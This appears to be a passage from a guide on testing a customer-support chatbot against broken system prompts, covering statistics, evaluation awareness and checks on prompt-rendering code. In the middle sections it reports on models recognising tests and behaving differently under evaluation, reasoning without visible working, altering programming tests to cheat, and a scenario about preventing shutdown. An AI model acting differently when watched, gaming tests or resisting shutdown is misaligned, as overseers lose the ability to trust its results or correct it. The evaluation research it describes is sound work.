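Retention measures whether a fault spoils the rest of the assistant's work:

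Retention = pass rate on undamaged instructions with the broken prompt ÷ pass rate on the same instructions with the clean prompt

Suppose the prompt also tells the assistant to answer in under 120 words and never to promise a delivery date. If the assistant passes 90% of these checks with the clean prompt and 81% with the broken one, retention is 0.81 ÷ 0.90, or 90%. The pass rates should appear next to the ratio, because an assistant that follows only 20% of its instructions with either prompt has 100% retention. The study of realistic tool faults calculated a similar ratio for two versions of an open model, and the larger version kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. A stronger model may therefore start from a higher score without resisting faults any better.

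Testers who use a model as a judge should tell it exactly what they changed in the prompt. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents rarely question altered inputs and frequently pass on corrupted information without checking it. A judge that sees only the broken prompt and a confident reply could make the same mistake. Testers should also have two people score a sample of replies independently. If the two often disagree about what counts as disclosure, the testers should clarify the definition before relying on a judge model's count.

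### Twelve inventions in 200 runs

All the results in this example are invented. Café Orrin replaces its refund limit with `{{refund_limit}}` and runs the 20 questions that need the limit ten times each. In 12 of the 200 runs, the assistant makes up a figure. The observed rate is 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when a rate is low, is

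(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of runs (200) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This comes to (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%.

If the assistant had made up nothing in 200 runs, the shop still couldn't conclude that it never does. With a true rate of 1.5%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing nothing made up in 200 runs (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A quick way to estimate the upper limit is to divide three by the number of runs, which gives 1.5% here. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, 1.9%, because it splits the 5% chance of error between both ends of the interval.

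In 100,000 conversations like those in the test, a 6% rate means about 6,000 invented limits, with an interval of roughly 3,500 to 10,200. Even a test result of zero invented limits would be compatible with 1,500. But these totals assume that the placeholder is broken in every conversation and that every customer asks about a refund. If the fault affects only the 2% of customers without an account, and a tenth of those ask about refunds, it matters in 200 of the 100,000 conversations. The shop should then expect about 12 invented limits, or 7 to 20 using the interval. The shop therefore can't judge how urgent the problem is from the fabrication rate alone.

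The interval also assumes that the 200 runs are independent, which is doubtful because they repeat only 20 questions. One awkwardly worded question could account for ten of the 12 inventions. Statisticians correct for this by reducing the effective number of runs. If the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.3, for example, 200 runs carry as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 2% to 16%. Asking 200 different questions once each would give a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

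Comparing a broken prompt with a clean one takes more runs than measuring either alone. Bhardwaj estimates that a tester needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. That estimate is consistent with a drop from 90% when the clean prompt's pass rate is already known. If the tester has to measure the clean rate too, the standard formula gives about 215 runs of each version to detect a drop from 90% to 80%.

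Bhardwaj puts the price of running a complex agent at $5 to $15 per run, so repeated tests soon become very expensive, although one reply from a support chatbot usually costs far less. Testers can save money by stopping as soon as the result is clear, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Bhardwaj also allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Café Orrin needs the third if it decides in advance that it can tolerate a 5% fabrication rate, because an interval of 3.5% to 10.2% includes rates both below and above 5%.

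### When a broken prompt looks like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion or recognition that it is being tested, and an unfilled placeholder such as `{{refund_limit}}` may trigger it. If the model then behaves more carefully, the test would underestimate how often it fabricates information with customers.

Such suspicion is now common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how often it acted on the possibility.

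Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect on behavior. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means there is evidence linking the model's sense of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior.

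Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

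Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation measured raised the score when the stated objective was right and lowered it when it was wrong. Similarly, models that correctly guessed that the test was about warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, so the sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction.

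A broken system prompt can lead a model to make several guesses of this kind. If the model thinks `{{refund_limit}}` is a test of honesty, it may admit that the limit is missing. If it thinks the tester wants to see whether it leaks its instructions, it may hide the gap. If it suspects a trick by the customer, it may refuse to discuss refunds at all. Café Orrin should therefore record what the model thinks is being tested, as well as whether it suspects a test.

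Researchers have had some success in making tests look more like real use. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the users and tools in a scenario to see how another model behaves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added a classifier that spots implausible moves by the auditor and has the auditor rewrite them before the tested model sees them. Anthropic's researchers also edited the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and background details. Together, the two measures cut evaluation awareness (a model's suspicion that it is being tested) in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2%, and the edited scenarios alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so a model that voiced suspicion in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16%. The figures count only suspicion that a model puts into words.

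Realistic materials also make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. The real materials raised it from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the tested model cheated by altering its programming tests didn't change significantly, but the experiment used only 50 audits for each setup.

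Neither approach can make the fault itself less suspicious. Anthropic distinguishes cues in a test's surroundings, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, from cues in the task, such as contradictory goals. Testers can remove the first kind, but removing the second changes what the test measures. An unfilled placeholder is part of the task. Replacing `{{refund_limit}}` with €50 would make the prompt more realistic, but it would also remove the fault being tested. In the coding study, too, real materials barely helped when the scenario itself was implausible. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials and reached 15.0% only after a rewrite of the scenario.

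A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem when the prompt is broken. A live assistant that receives `{{refund_limit}}` can suspect a test too, so suspicion caused by the fault is part of the behavior the shop wants to measure. Bias comes from the other differences between the test and a real conversation, and a shop that starts from its production prompt has already removed many of them.

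Running the test with a clean prompt shows how often the model suspects a test for reasons other than the fault. If the model mentions a test in 3% of runs with the clean prompt and 20% with the broken one, the fault accounts for most of the suspicion. If it does so in 40% of runs with the clean prompt, the questions or tools look artificial and should be fixed first. Discarding every run in which the model suspects a test would make recognition of the fault look rarer than it is, because a model that suspects a test has often noticed the fault.

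The judge has to separate noticing a fault from suspecting a test. "My refund limit is missing" is recognition of the fault, while "they want to see whether I'll invent a limit" is evaluation awareness. Kissane and his colleagues made a similar distinction in their instructions to the judge, which excluded cases where a model was merely responding to facts within the scenario. Both counts are minimums, since a model may notice something without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Noticing an unfilled placeholder surely takes less reasoning than that, so a model could do it without writing anything.

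Real customer messages would make the test more convincing. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would have continued them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that a model can still recognise such a replay if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. If an earlier reply in a saved Café Orrin conversation contains "I can refund up to €50", the assistant can find the missing limit there. The shop should replay only the customer's first message, or check the rest of the conversation for the removed value.

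Writing new messages in the style of real ones may not work as well. Kissane and his colleagues tried this with tests based on ordinary chat and saw no substantial improvement in realism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled even genuine coding sessions as tests, so a test that never aroused suspicion would not match real use.

### Testing the code that builds the prompt

In all of these runs, the tester damages the finished text by hand, so they test the model but don't show whether Café Orrin's software would ever produce that text. To find that out, the shop has to test the renderer with damaged data, such as a customer without an account, an empty refund field or a name saved in the wrong encoding. These tests don't need a language model, so the shop can run hundreds of them in seconds, and they give the same result every time. They are useful even if the model handles 95%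 of broken prompts well, because preventing a broken prompt is better than replying carefully to one.

The first test is strict rendering. The tester turns on the setting that raises an error for a missing value, then removes each value in turn and confirms that the renderer either stops or uses the fallback the shop chose for that slot. Tian and colleagues recommend automatic tests that run whenever the prompt or the model changes. A customer's record can go missing without either changing, so the software also has to check every prompt just before sending it.

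One check searches the finished prompt for leftover braces and for words such as "undefined", "null" and "[object Object]". It needs a list of intended placeholders to ignore. Searching for "None" is less reliable because the word also appears in normal sentences, such as "None of our machines use pods". The software can avoid that problem by checking each value before inserting it. For example, it can reject "None" as a refund limit because the limit should be an amount of money.

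Encoding errors need a separate check. The character � is nearly always a sign of damage. For text like "CafÃ©", the software can try encoding the value as Windows-1252 and decoding the result as UTF-8. If this succeeds and changes the value, the value was probably garbled. A correct "Café" would fail to decode. Searching for "Ã" is less reliable because it would also flag "SÃO PAULO". The software should check each value separately, because if it converted the whole prompt at once, one correct accent elsewhere could make the conversion fail and the damage would be missed.

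Finally, the software should save the exact text it sends, along with the template version and the source of each value, as the last step before sending. A log of only the template or the values would show what the developers intended rather than what the model received. Even the saved text can be incomplete, since a model's own chat template or a hidden prompt from the provider can change it afterwards. Prompts often contain customers' names and order histories, so the shop also has to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the entries.

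| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rendering | Missing or misspelt names | Values that exist but are empty, outdated or wrong |
| Search for braces and programming words | Unfilled placeholders, "undefined" | Blanks and plausible defaults |
| Encoding check | "CafÃ©", � | Characters that other software silently dropped |
| List of required sections | A blank safety policy | A safety policy that is three years old |
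| Saved final prompt | Nothing until someone reads it | Text added or removed after sending |

Most of these checks examine the form of the text, so they can miss silent faults, which are errors in meaning. For example, a prompt with last winter's returns rule and two contradictory refund rules would pass every automatic check in the table if it had all its sections and no missing values, braces or garbled characters.

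Catching these faults takes information from outside the text. The shop could give every seasonal rule an expiry date and have the software leave the rule out after that date. It could compare the refund limit in the prompt with the one in the customer's record, which would catch a default that had replaced the real value. For contradictions, it could run checks like Mason's, or have a second model review the finished prompt whenever the support team or the lawyers change their text. Each of these methods catches only faults that somebody has anticipated.

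If a manager discovers in March that the assistant has been accepting returns under last winter's rule, the shop can search its saved prompts for every conversation that included the rule and contact the customers who relied on it. The shop can then add the faulty prompt to its test copies, where it will be more realistic than the prompts testers invent.
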